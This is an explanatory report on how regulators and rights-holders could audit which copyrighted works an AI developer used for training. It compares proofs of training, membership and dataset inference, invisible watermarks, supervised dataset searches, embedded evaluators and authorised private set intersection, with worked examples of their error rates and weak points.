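Copyright owners may not want to check proofs of training themselves, so *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), a short paper for a workshop on generative AI and law, proposes that a government agency check each proof once for everyone. The developer would commit to its model and dataset, then prove to the agency that it had trained the model correctly on that data. If satisfied, the agency would endorse the commitment. An author could then ask the developer about a particular work and receive a proof that it was or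 wasn't in the endorsed dataset.

This division of labour suits a regulator, because the check that needs heavy computation happens only once and each author's check needs little. Sun and Zhang tested only the second kind of check, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With a standard hash function, a verifier needed 17 seconds to check 1,000 images that were all in the dataset, and about 0.05 seconds for 1,000 that were all absent. They found no image for which the developer could lie about membership. For comparison, they cite a maximum accuracy of 63.7% for membership inference.

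Authors would have to trust the agency to check the proofs properly, but neither they nor the developer would have to trust it with secrets, because the proofs are designed to hide the dataset and the model's parameters from the agency too. The computationally demanding part of the scheme was only sketched, not worked out in full.

### Skipping the training steps

Language models are far larger than anything in Sharma's tests. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) made proofs practical for a language model by leaving the training steps out of the proof. In this system, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset and gives the data to a developer, who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further) on that data.

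When the model answers a question, the developer proves four things:

- The authority signed the description of the dataset.
- The developer correctly subtracted the old parameters from the new ones.
- It correctly computed a short fingerprint of the difference for each layer of the model.
- The proof belongs to this particular question and answer.

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 800 examples of medical questions. The proof for 32 layers took under 1.5 seconds on a laptop. The reported times for 8, 16 and 32 layers match those for one, two and three datasets to a hundredth of a millisecond, so at least one set of figures may be a copying error.

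The four proofs in Namazi and colleagues' system don't establish the statistical guarantee they claim, that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the claimed data. The fingerprint shows that the developer used the parameters it committed to, but nothing shows that those parameters came from training on the signed dataset. A developer could fine-tune on pirated textbooks, attach the hospital's signed description and pass every check. This wouldn't count as an attack under the formal definition, which covers only developers who use a description that the authority never signed.

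The system proves that an authority approved a certain dataset, but not that the developer trained the model on it. It would suit a regulator that already trusted the developer to use the approved data.

### Proving the fine-tuning itself

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that proves the training steps and reduces the computation needed by training fewer parameters. It uses LoRA, a common method that freezes the original model and trains small additional matrices called adapters. If a layer has a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16 million. With a LoRA adapter of rank 8, training changes only two thin matrices, which have 64,000 numbers between them.

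The developer commits to every training example together with a label recording its source, licence and processing. It also commits to a policy, such as which licences are acceptable and how many medical examples it may use in each pass through the data. For each training step, it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and followed the policy, and that the adapters were updated correctly. It then combines these proofs into one.

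The developer can choose batches publicly or privately. With public selection, anyone can use a published random seed to work out which examples went into each batch. This provides the evidence of inclusion that Sharma's protocol lacks. With private selection, the developer proves only that each example was in the dataset and that the totals stayed within the policy.

Proving one step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the adapters, and the final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes. One of the training sets had 200,000 examples, and the standard batch size was 64, so a single pass would take 3,125 steps. Proving all of them at the reported speed would take about 15 to 27 hours. These times are difficult to compare with other systems because the description of the training configuration omits the name of the base model.

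As with dataset cards, errors in the labels carry over into the result, so a pirated novel labelled "licensed" would pass. A regulator could require rights-holders to sign the labels, or could check each committed example against a licensed list as Sharma does.

### How far the proofs are from a frontier model

The systems that prove the most about training data have worked only on small models or small parts of large ones.

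| System | What it proves about the data | Largest test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others | The model came from the committed dataset | Logistic regression with 1,024 features | About an hour, plus up to 10 minutes |
| Kaizen | The same | Image classifier with 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step |
| Sun and Zhang | A particular item is or isn't in an endorsed dataset | 50,000 images, membership only | Up to 17 seconds to check 1,000 images |
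| Sharma | The model came from the committed dataset, and which records are on another party's list, if rows and columns match | Regression with 23 features and 256 records | 3 seconds per step, plus 4.5 milliseconds per record |
| Namazi and colleagues | An authority signed the description of a dataset | Language model with eight billion parameters | Under 1.5 seconds per answer |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The adapters came from committed examples whose labels met a policy | LoRA adapters for a language model | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |

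Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but older open models give an idea of how far proofs of training are from covering them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as the classifier in Kaizen's test. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while Kaizen needs 15 minutes to prove a step of about 15 billion. If proving time grew in proportion to the arithmetic, proving Meta's whole training run would take one machine tens of billions of years, too long to make practical by adding any realistic number of machines.

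For models of that size, a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, such as Liu and Sharma's replay of a random sample of training steps. Complete proofs are more promising for fine-tuning. Many companies build products by fine-tuning someone else's model on a few hundred thousand examples, and a proof that takes a day could be worthwhile if a licence or a regulator required it.

A proof of fine-tuning starts from the original model and covers only the data added afterwards. A company could take a model that someone else had trained on pirated books, fine-tune it on licensed ones, and prove that every example it used was licensed.

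## The case for testing the model and inspecting the developer's records

Private set intersection (PSI) and proofs of training both start from data that the developer submits. An auditor can instead ignore that submission and either test the finished model for traces of particular texts or search the developer's data and records under supervision.

### Membership inference

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the corpus, so a model usually predicts a text better if it was trained on that text. In membership inference, an auditor measures how well the model predicts a text to estimate whether the text was in the training corpus.

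A common measure is perplexity. For a text of L tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower figure suggests that the text was in the corpus. Another measure, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens. Any model can finish "once upon a", but a minor character's surname is much easier to predict after training on the book.

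Neither measure is reliable by itself, because a model may also predict a text well if it is full of clichés or if other websites quote it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* includes a test of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on scientific papers from the Pile, the public dataset it was trained on. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen papers, perplexity identified only 4.2% of the papers in the training data.

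The framework, published in November 2026, does better by combining several measures and looking at a document passage by passage:

1. The auditor splits each document into passages and calculates several scores for each one.
2. A simple statistical model combines the scores. The auditor fits it on documents already known to be in or out of the training data.
3. The auditor compares each passage with passages from unseen documents, which gives it a p-value. A low p-value means that few unseen passages scored as high.
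4. The auditor combines the passages' p-values into one score for the document.
5. The auditor compares that score with the scores of a separate set of unseen documents, which gives the document its own p-value.

Suppose the last step compares a novel with 99 novels that the model never trained on. If the novel outscores all 99, its p-value is 1/100. A novel that the model never trained on would have at most a 1% chance of doing this, provided it resembles the other 99.

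A model may retain a few passages of a long book and almost nothing of the rest, so step 4 has to allow for this. The framework converts each passage's p-value, p, to cot(πp) and averages the results. A passage with a p-value of 0.01 contributes about 32, and one with a p-value of 0.5 contributes 0. If a document has one passage at 0.01 and seven at 0.5, its score is about 4, compared with 0 if all eight were at 0.5. The one low p-value would lower a plain average of the p-values only from 0.5 to about 0.44.

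| Documents | Model | Training documents found at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pythia-6.9B, pre-training | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic web text | Pythia-2.8B after ten passes of fine-tuning | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama-3.2-3B after two passes of fine-tuning | 53.5% | 82.1% |

Of the three, the papers are the most similar to a commercial web corpus. At the stricter setting, the test missed about 84% of the papers used in training, so a negative result is almost no evidence that a developer left a book out.

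The method also needs some cooperation from the developer. The auditor must obtain the probability of each token, but many chatbots return only text. The documents for step 2 may also have to come from the developer, although old Wikipedia articles, which most developers probably used, might work instead.

### Dataset inference

A publisher may not need to know which of its titles a developer used, at least at first. Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once. Small differences in how well a model predicts each text add up across the collection, just as a coin's slight bias becomes clear over ten thousand tosses. Maini and others, who proposed the method in 2024, compared a collection's average score with the average for unseen texts.

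The November framework compares the full range of scores instead of the averages, so it can also detect a collection in which a few documents score very high and the rest look ordinary. The auditor measures the difference between the collection and a set of unseen documents, then shuffles the documents between the two groups many times, measuring the difference after each shuffle. If almost no shuffle produces a difference as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for it.

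This test flagged about 75% of 30-paper collections and all 100-paper collections when half the papers came from the training data. It was much weaker when the developer had used only a small part of the collection. With synthetic web text, it flagged between 9% and 26% of collections in which one document in ten came from the training data.

The publisher with 13,000 titles should test the 9,000 unlicensed ones separately. If it also included the 4,000 titles licensed to the developer, those alone could produce a positive result, which would not show that the developer had used any unlicensed titles.

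### Controlling false identifications

The publisher needs the titles to sue or to check a particular entry on the declared list. Suppose the developer used 100 of the 9,000 unlicensed books, and the auditor tests each book at the 1% false-positive rate. If the test performed as it did on the scientific papers, it would correctly flag about 16 books and wrongly flag 89, so most of the accusations would be false.

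The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong entries on the final list. The auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position r with (r/m) × q, where m is the number of texts and q is the share of errors the auditor will accept. Suppose there are five books, q is 10%, and the p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the auditor lists only the first three books.

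The framework kept the average share of errors below 10% in its main experiments, but it found far fewer documents than one might expect from the collection test. The table shows the results when half the documents in each collection came from the training data.

| Documents | Collections flagged | Training documents identified |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
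| Synthetic web text | 96.7% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | 100% | About 75% |

A large catalogue also needs many comparison texts. With 999 unseen books for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. For a catalogue of 9,000 titles and an accepted error share of 10%, the procedure would then list nothing unless at least 90 titles qualified together. A developer that had used 50 of the 9,000 would go undetected, however strong the evidence for each.

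The procedure is cautious because it allows for the possibility that every text is unseen. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reduces this caution by first estimating how many texts the developer used. The p-values of unseen texts spread evenly between 0 and 1, while few training texts have p-values near 1. If all of 1,000 texts were unseen, about 100 would have p-values above 0.9. If only 60 do, roughly 60% of the texts are unseen. The auditor can then multiply every p-value by 0.6, so more of them pass. The actual method estimates the density of p-values at 1 and corrects for bias, but the reasoning is the same.

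In a test on Pythia-1.4B with a 5% target for the share of false identifications, the new method's share was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But the new method finds few training texts when the target is low. In one set of tests, it found between 1.7% and 5.9% of them with a 10% target, depending on the score, and between 29% and 53% with a 30% target. On GPT-NeoX-20B, it found 86% of the training texts with a 50% target.

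A plaintiff would be unlikely to take a list like that to court. Liu and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which Strike 3, a film company, accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 of its films, with potential damages of more than $350 million. Even a 5% error rate would put about 120 films on a list of that length by mistake. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over many audits, so the rate on any single list could be higher, and it is proven only in the limit as the number of texts grows.

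### Why unseen texts are hard to find

Every error rate above depends on comparison texts that the model never trained on and that otherwise resemble the texts under test. An auditor can easily meet either condition alone. The model cannot have trained on articles published after its training ended, but those articles discuss new events and use new names. A model may predict a 2019 novel better than a 2026 novel only because it trained on other writing from 2019.

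A test that separates the two groups of books in BookTection, a set of excerpts that the November framework also uses, may partly be measuring age. The 105 presumed training books came out in or before 2021, and the 60 unseen books came out in 2023. The experiment on scientific papers avoids this problem because the creators of the Pile kept some papers from the same source out of training. Commercial developers rarely publish a set like this. A publisher could use its own unpublished manuscripts, but it may have rejected them because they were worse or stranger than the books it published.

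*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* includes a formula for how much a mismatched comparison set can raise the false-positive limit. If the comparison scores differ from those of truly comparable unseen texts by at most δ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, the limit rises by up to δ. A δ of 0.04 could turn a 1% limit into 5%. The auditor can't measure δ directly without knowing which of the disputed texts are unseen. In the medical experiment, using too many long answers for comparison pushed the share of false identifications above the 10% target when few of the records came from training.

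*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and others (2025), who argued that this difficulty undermines membership inference as proof of training. In court, the developer's expert would ask why the publisher chose those comparison books, and the publisher would have to show that they differ from its own books only in whether the developer trained on them. The publisher might also have to explain that a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance that the developer used the book.

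Getting the model to reproduce a passage word for word seems more persuasive, but models never reproduce most of their training texts this way, and the model could have learned the passage from a quotation on another site. According to Li and colleagues, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini has advised against using his results on such reproduction in copyright litigation.

A positive test is more useful early in a dispute. It could support a request to inspect the developer's records, or help a regulator decide which part of a declared list to question. Li and colleagues suggest that technical results might lead judges to presume unauthorised use. In practice, the developer would then have to rebut that presumption from its own records. That seems a fair way to use uncertain evidence, as long as the developer has a real chance to show the test was wrong.

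### Marks planted before release

A rights-holder can avoid the search for comparable texts by planting a random mark in its documents before releasing them. Li and colleagues built their marks from 121 Unicode characters that computers store but don't display, so readers see the original text. Each mark has a cue and a reply, and a model fine-tuned on the marked documents may learn to produce the reply after the cue.

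The method works as follows:

1. A trusted body gives the publisher, say, 100 random marks that nobody has used before.
2. The publisher picks one at random, publishes a commitment to its choice and hides the mark in its documents. It keeps the other 99 unused.
3. Later, the auditor sends the suspect model passages containing the cue and counts how often the reply comes back.
4. The auditor repeats the test with the 99 unused marks. The publisher claims that the developer used its documents only if the planted mark scores above zero and ranks first.

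If the model never trained on the documents, the planted mark has at most a 1% chance of coming first among the 100 marks, because the publisher chose it at random. This limit holds whatever the topic or age of the documents. With 1,000 marks, the limit would be 0.1%. The commitment stops the publisher from trying all the marks first and then claiming to have planted the winner. The auditor needs only the model's text output, not its probabilities.

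Li and colleagues tested the marks on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using blog posts, poems and news articles. They detected 29 of 30 planted marks, and no unused mark produced its reply in more than 100,000 attempts. Replies were rare when only a handful of documents carried a mark. For the blog posts, they became much more frequent at around 40 to 60 marked documents. Up to 50 marks could share one dataset without interfering with each other.

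Li and colleagues estimated that the chance of missing a mark with 50 marked documents was below one in a trillion in every setting they list. This estimate is far too optimistic because they assumed that every passage gives the auditor an independent chance of success. For Mistral and 40 news articles, the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵, yet one of the five marks in that setting produced no replies. The model had apparently not learned that mark, so asking again with another passage from the same documents would not have helped. The observed rate of one miss in 30 marks is a better guide, though the sample is small.

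The marks survived six standard procedures for cleaning web text, including those used for C4 and the Pile. But they are lost if a developer rewrites the text or deliberately strips out invisible characters. Neither step makes a false accusation more likely. The experiments covered only fine-tuning with small adapters, mostly on about 1,000 documents, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the marks would work for pre-training on a web-scale corpus.

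Planted marks can't help with books already in circulation. For new works, a publisher could put one mark in the files it delivers under licence and another in the copies it sells to the public. If the model gave the reply tied to the public mark, the publisher would have evidence that the developer had used a public copy. Neither a comparison of titles nor ordinary membership inference can establish which copy was used. Both sides would have to remove the invisible characters before hashing documents for PSI, or copies of the same text would fail to match.

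### Searching a dataset without seeing it

Testing the model can suggest that something is missing from a declared list, but an auditor needs access to the data to produce a complete one. The writers who sued OpenAI got access by sending representatives to a secure room. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined, which develops software for privacy-preserving research, tried a remote version, described in OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*.

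EleutherAI held a non-public training dataset of more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator wanted to know whether it contained information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and the respiratory virus RSV. These were relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous biological agents. Most of the dataset was ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied documents with many references to the three stand-ins.

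The evaluator never saw the documents. It received mock data with the same structure as the real data, wrote and tested a search program on it, and submitted the program through OpenMined's software, PySyft. EleutherAI could read the code, ask for changes, and approve it to run on the real data. EleutherAI then inspected the results and released only a summary. The developer's side could therefore refuse both before and after the search.

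The program ranked documents by how often a search term appeared in them, giving more weight to terms that were rare in the collection. It flagged roughly 60 documents.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The poor results for RSV and influenza are due more to the keyword search than to the arrangement, since PySyft can run any program written in Python. A publisher could submit one that looked for passages from its novels, allowed for small changes in wording and returned only a count. This would be an advantage over PSI, which compares exact items. But the evaluator could calculate these percentages only because the project already had a list of relevant documents. In a real audit, the evaluator would have to measure the program's accuracy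 beforehand on other data.

The developer also reads the search program, so it would see any unreleased titles a publisher included there. An earlier trial suggests a way to keep them hidden. According to OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, the UK institute and Anthropic ran a safety evaluation without Anthropic seeing the institute's biology dataset or the institute seeing Anthropic's model. A publisher's catalogue could presumably replace the biology dataset, though OpenMined says the feature for hiding the evaluator's code is still in development.

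Another unsolved problem, according to OpenMined, is how to assure the evaluator that the search ran on the data the developer promised. A developer could load a cleaned-up copy of its corpus and approve every query. Remote searching therefore has the same weakness as a declared list, unless someone can link the searched files to the training run.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

An inspector working inside the company would be better placed to make that connection. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators in, but to study the safety of their models, not the sources of their data.

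Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access". Anthropic lists training information among the commercially sensitive facts it cannot publish, and offers evaluators access instead. METR's task is to assess risks, which does not require listing training sources or checking licences.

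OpenAI's programme explicitly allows outside assessors to see some training data. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, under which assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", source code and technical documents, depending on what each assessment needs. The assessments concern alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It will get records of the model's attempts. These are training data in a sense, but they would not show where OpenAI obtained its books.

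OpenAI also controls how much each assessor can see. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research group can request more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A similar restriction in a provenance audit could keep an inspector from seeing the relevant folder.

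Evaluators with good access may still be unable to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a reply dated 4 December that they make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

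### Building an independent inventory

Evaluators with a different mandate could use similar access to compile an inventory of training sources. They could examine storage systems, download logs, invoices from data suppliers and the configuration files that specify which datasets a training run loads. They could find an undeclared source in a configuration file without first guessing that it existed. Membership inference requires that guess, because an auditor can test a model only for texts the auditor already has.

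An inventory can also be wrong. Companies store data that they never use for training, so a file on a server is weaker evidence than an entry in a training log. A developer may also have deleted files before the inspectors arrived, or kept them on a system the inspectors didn't know about. Inspectors would need the power to choose where to look, which a court order or a statute could give them, but a contract that the developer can narrow at will does not.

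Once the inspectors had their inventory, they could still use PSI to compare it, rather than the declared list, with the publishers' catalogues. They could also compare the inventory with the declared list directly, or sample from the inventory to estimate how much the developer had left out. If the rules fixed the form of the result in advance, such as a count of unlicensed titles, the developer would have less excuse to redact it.

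## What the audit reveals about the corpus

The result of private set intersection (PSI) reveals some information about a developer's sources. The protocol protects only information outside the agreed output, so whether the corpus stays private depends on who chooses the items to compare and how often they may compare them.

### What the output shows

Suppose a publisher runs a two-party audit and receives the result. In the terms of Falzon and Markatou's *Re-visiting Authorized Private Set Intersection*, the publisher is the client and the developer is the server. Under their definition, the publisher learns which of its titles the developer declared and how many sources the developer declared in total, but not the names of the other sources. In many protocols, the developer also learns the length of the publisher's list.

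Repeated audits reveal more. If the developer's list has 8,000 items in March with 310 matches, and 8,450 in June with 355, the publisher learns that the list has grown by 450 sources, that 45 more of its own titles are on it, and roughly when the developer added them. Falzon and Markatou's protocols let a client reuse its list without the server being able to tell. But that protects only the messages, and the publisher can still compare the results of the two audits.

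Price totals can also reveal more than intended. The ICO warns that if one item has a much larger value than the others, the total shows whether that item matched. For example, if a corpus owner checked a legal database licensed for £2 million alongside novels at £200 each, the total would show whether the database was in the corpus.

### Entering titles one does not own

All of this assumes that the publisher enters its own catalogue, but it could enter guesses instead. *Linear-Complexity Private Set Intersection Protocols Secure in Malicious Model*, by De Cristofaro, Kim and Tsudik, describes a client that follows the protocol but fills its list with its best guesses about what is on the server's list. In the extreme case, the client claims to have every possible item.

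Suppose a developer declares 20,000 web domains and a publisher owns 40 websites. The publisher enters its 40 domains along with 99,960 of the most visited domains. If 12,000 of the developer's domains are on that list, the publisher learns the names of 60% of the domains the developer declared. It could sell those names to a rival developer.

Malicious security doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict what a party enters. The benchmark for security is an imaginary trusted third party, and even that party would accept the 100,000 domains without checking who owned them and return the same 12,000 matches.

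Guesses can also be informed. Goel and colleagues give the example of a messaging app that compares a new user's contacts with its list of members. People tend to know others who live nearby, so the app's operator could enter every phone number with the user's area code and find contacts who had never joined the app. A publisher could similarly start with the sources that other developers are known to use.

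The developer could limit how many items the publisher may enter. With a limit of 1,000, the publisher in the example can enter 960 guesses alongside its own 40 domains, so it needs 105 audits to try all its guesses. This would take almost nine years with monthly audits, or two with weekly ones. Twenty publishers that divided the guesses among themselves could finish in six monthly rounds. A limit therefore slows guessing but doesn't prevent it, and a limit that is too low also keeps out honest publishers with long catalogues. The ICO recommends limiting the number of runs as well, and writing the limit into the data-sharing agreement.

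Guessing is harder in multi-party PSI, because a regulator that invents titles learns nothing about them unless the licensors entered them too. Pooling the licensors' lists removes this protection, since a single dishonest licensor can then add guesses to the pool.

### Having a judge sign each title

De Cristofaro and colleagues argue that only checking the client's items in advance will solve the problem. Falzon and Markatou credit the idea to Camenisch and Zaverucha, who proposed in 2009 that a trusted body certify the parties' sets. In authorised PSI, as the approach became known, a judge signs each of the client's items, and an unsigned item cannot match.

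The developer must be able to verify the signatures without seeing the titles. De Cristofaro and Tsudik found a way to do this, and their 2010 paper with Kim made it secure against malicious parties. A toy version with very small numbers shows the idea:

1. The judge publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33.
2. A title has the hash 2. The judge signs it by computing 2⁷, which leaves 29. Anyone can verify the signature, because 29³ leaves 2 again.
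3. The developer chooses a secret key, 2, and raises each of its own hashes to that power. Its label for this title is 2² = 4.
4. The publisher sends its signature, 29. The developer raises it to the power 3 × 2 = 6, which leaves 4, so the labels match.
5. A publisher with no signature might send the hash itself. But 2⁶ leaves 31, which doesn't match.

In step 4, the 3 turns the signature back into the hash and the 2 applies the developer's key. In the real protocol, the publisher also masks its signature with a random number that it can remove later, and the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

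The judge then goes offline. It takes no part in the comparison and doesn't learn which titles matched.

Once the judge has signed, Falzon and Markatou's newer protocol needs only one message, in which the developer sends its encoded list. The publisher can recover only the titles for which it has signatures. The publisher sends nothing during the comparison, so the amount of data sent depends only on the developer's list.

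Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025) also designed what they call a "laconic" protocol for authenticated inputs, in which the receiver's message is the same length however many items the receiver has. If publishers used it to audit training data, a small press and a multinational would send messages of equal size, so the developer couldn't estimate the length of a catalogue from the traffic. The researchers propose the protocol for moderating content in encrypted messaging and for watchlists in anonymous digital cash, not for training data.

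In these protocols, the judge signs only the client's items. De Cristofaro and colleagues considered certifying the server's items too, but left this for later work because the server learns nothing from the comparison. In an audit, authorisation therefore protects the developer from a prying publisher, but the developer can still submit a false list.

It also does not stop publishers from sharing honest results. If fifty publishers each learned which of its own titles matched and they combined the results, they would have most of the books on the declared list. Preventing this would require each publisher to sign a confidentiality agreement, the kind of promise that PSI was meant to make unnecessary.

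### Showing the judge only a sample

Authorisation moves the privacy problem to the judge, who sees the publisher's whole catalogue. Falzon and Markatou published Partial-APSI in 2025 to address this. The publisher commits to every title and sends the commitments to the judge. The judge picks some at random and asks the publisher to open them. If those titles are genuine, the judge authorises the entire list. The judge must do the picking because the publisher could otherwise open only titles it owned.

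The table shows how likely the judge is to find at least one invented title in a list of 13,000.

| Invented titles | Judge opens 130 (1%) | Judge opens 1,300 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A small sample is therefore enough to stop large-scale guessing, but it is much less likely to catch a publisher that adds ten well-chosen guesses, such as the names of ten data suppliers.

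The calculation assumes that the judge rejects a list with even one bad entry, which may be too strict for real catalogues. If 1% of an honest publisher's records were wrong because rights had expired or reverted to the author, a list of 13,000 titles would contain 130 errors, and a judge who opened a tenth of the list would almost certainly find some. If the judge tolerated some errors, however, a publisher could include some deliberate guesses without being rejected.

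Partial-APSI also has weaker security than full authorisation. Its proof covers a client that adds false items but otherwise follows the protocol, whereas the full version is secure against a client that breaks the protocol in any way. The judge in Partial-APSI is semi-honest, and in both versions Falzon and Markatou assume that the judge doesn't collude with the server. If the judge shared what it saw, the developer would learn what the publisher wanted to hide.

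The first version of Partial-APSI sent a lot of data, partly because the judge had to sign every item. The protocol in *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI* (Koster, Falzon and Markatou, 2025) reduced the data about 21-fold for lists of 2²⁰ (about a million) items. It was also about six times faster on a local network.

### Making guesses expensive

Koster and colleagues also considered what a rational party would do if it had to pay when caught. They calculated how large the payout must be for honest input to be the best strategy. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified case. Let G be what a publisher gains from undetected guesses, q the chance that the judge detects them, and P the payout. Cheating is unprofitable on average if

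q · P > (1 − q) · G

Suppose the names of ten data suppliers are worth £100,000 to a rival. If the judge opens 1% of the list and has a 10% chance of finding an invented title, the payout must exceed £900,000. If the judge opens 10%, the chance rises to 65% and a payout of about £54,000 is enough. A small press could not risk £900,000, so the judge would have to open more titles to keep the payout affordable. Someone would also have to estimate what the names are worth to a rival, and the developer is likely to give a high figure.

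Charging for matches is another option, though it suits companies trading data better than it suits an investigation. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) describes Anesidora, a multi-party protocol in which a buyer starts the comparison and pays the other parties in proportion to the number of their items it learns about. This would make 12,000 matches expensive for a publisher that was guessing. But it would also charge an honest publisher for finding out that a developer had used its books without permission, and the publisher whose books were used most would pay the most.

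### Who could be the judge

The judge must confirm that a publisher has rights in the titles it wants to check. Several bodies could do part of this, though none was set up for it.

| Possible judge | What it could confirm | What it would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright office | That the publisher registered the work | Which works the publisher wants to check | No machine-readable list, and many works are unregistered |
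| Collecting society | That a member has asked it to manage the work | Little about its members' published titles | It represents rights-holders, so developers may not trust it |
| Audit firm | That contracts support a sample of the titles | The contracts in the sample | The publisher probably pays it |
| AI regulator | Whatever the law lets it ask for | The catalogue, and the matches if it is also the receiver | Nobody has certified the regulator's own list |

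An audit firm is closest to the kind of judge Falzon and Markatou had in mind. In one example, a social media company wants to know how many people who saw a shop's advert then bought something, and an auditor first vouches for the shop's customer list. Copyright is harder to verify than a customer list, because one publisher may hold the British rights to a novel and another the American rights. The judge could sign the title for both publishers, since each has a reason to ask about it.

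A publisher's choice of titles to check can reveal what it is interested in, even if its catalogue is public. A publisher that suddenly asks a judge to authorise 300 crime novels is probably preparing a claim about them. It could hide its interest by having its entire backlist authorised at regular intervals. Forthcoming titles are more sensitive, but publishers could usually leave them out, because a developer is very unlikely to have trained on a manuscript that nobody outside the publisher has seen.

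A regulator's approved list has no ownership to certify, because nobody owns the sources on it. If the regulator published the list, developers could check that it contained no sources added just to probe their training data. If the list stayed private, an independent body could check that the regulator had approved every source before signing it.

In a July talk, *Partial Authorized Private Set Intersection*, Koster (2026) asked whether zero-knowledge proofs could replace the judge. A publisher might prove that a registry had signed every title on its list without revealing the titles. Audits would then no longer need a judge, but they would still need a trusted registry, because no calculation on a list of titles can establish who owns them.

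### Reporting only a count

The parties could agree that the receiver learns only how many items match. Falzon and Markatou credit Debnath and others with an authorised version of PSI that has this output. The publisher in the earlier example would then have learned that 12,000 of its guesses were right, but not which ones.

A dishonest client can learn which titles matched by running the comparison more than once. If 9,000 titles give a count of 100, and the same list without one novel gives 99, then that novel matched. A client whose list of 1,024 titles contains a single match could find it in ten runs by halving the list each time. The developer could refuse lists below a minimum length, but that wouldn't prevent the first method, which uses two long lists.

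A minimum length also creates a new way to cheat. Carpent, Hwang and Tsudik point out in *Element Distinctness and Bounded Input Size in Private Set Intersection* that a client can meet the minimum by entering one genuine item many times. Authorised PSI doesn't prevent this, because every copy has a valid signature.

Repeated entries are especially harmful when the output is a count. Suppose a publisher enters novel A once, B twice, C four times and D eight times. If the protocol counts every matching entry and returns 9, the publisher knows that A and D matched and that B and C didn't, because only 1 + 8 gives 9. With 8,191 entries, it could learn which of 13 titles matched in a single run. Some protocols are immune, such as those that turn a list into a polynomial, where duplicates drop out automatically.

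Carpent and colleagues' remedy is a proof that all the items are different. It is based on a puzzle in which a colour-blind friend hides two billiard balls behind his back, perhaps swaps them, and asks whether he did. Someone who sees two different colours always knows, but if the balls are identical, they can only guess and will be right half the time. In the protocol, the publisher encrypts its titles, and the developer disguises and shuffles the encrypted versions. The publisher then decrypts them and must say how the developer shuffled them. If two titles are the same, the publisher can't tell which is which, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is at most one in a million. For 13,000 titles, twenty rounds would take the developer 260,000 encryptions.

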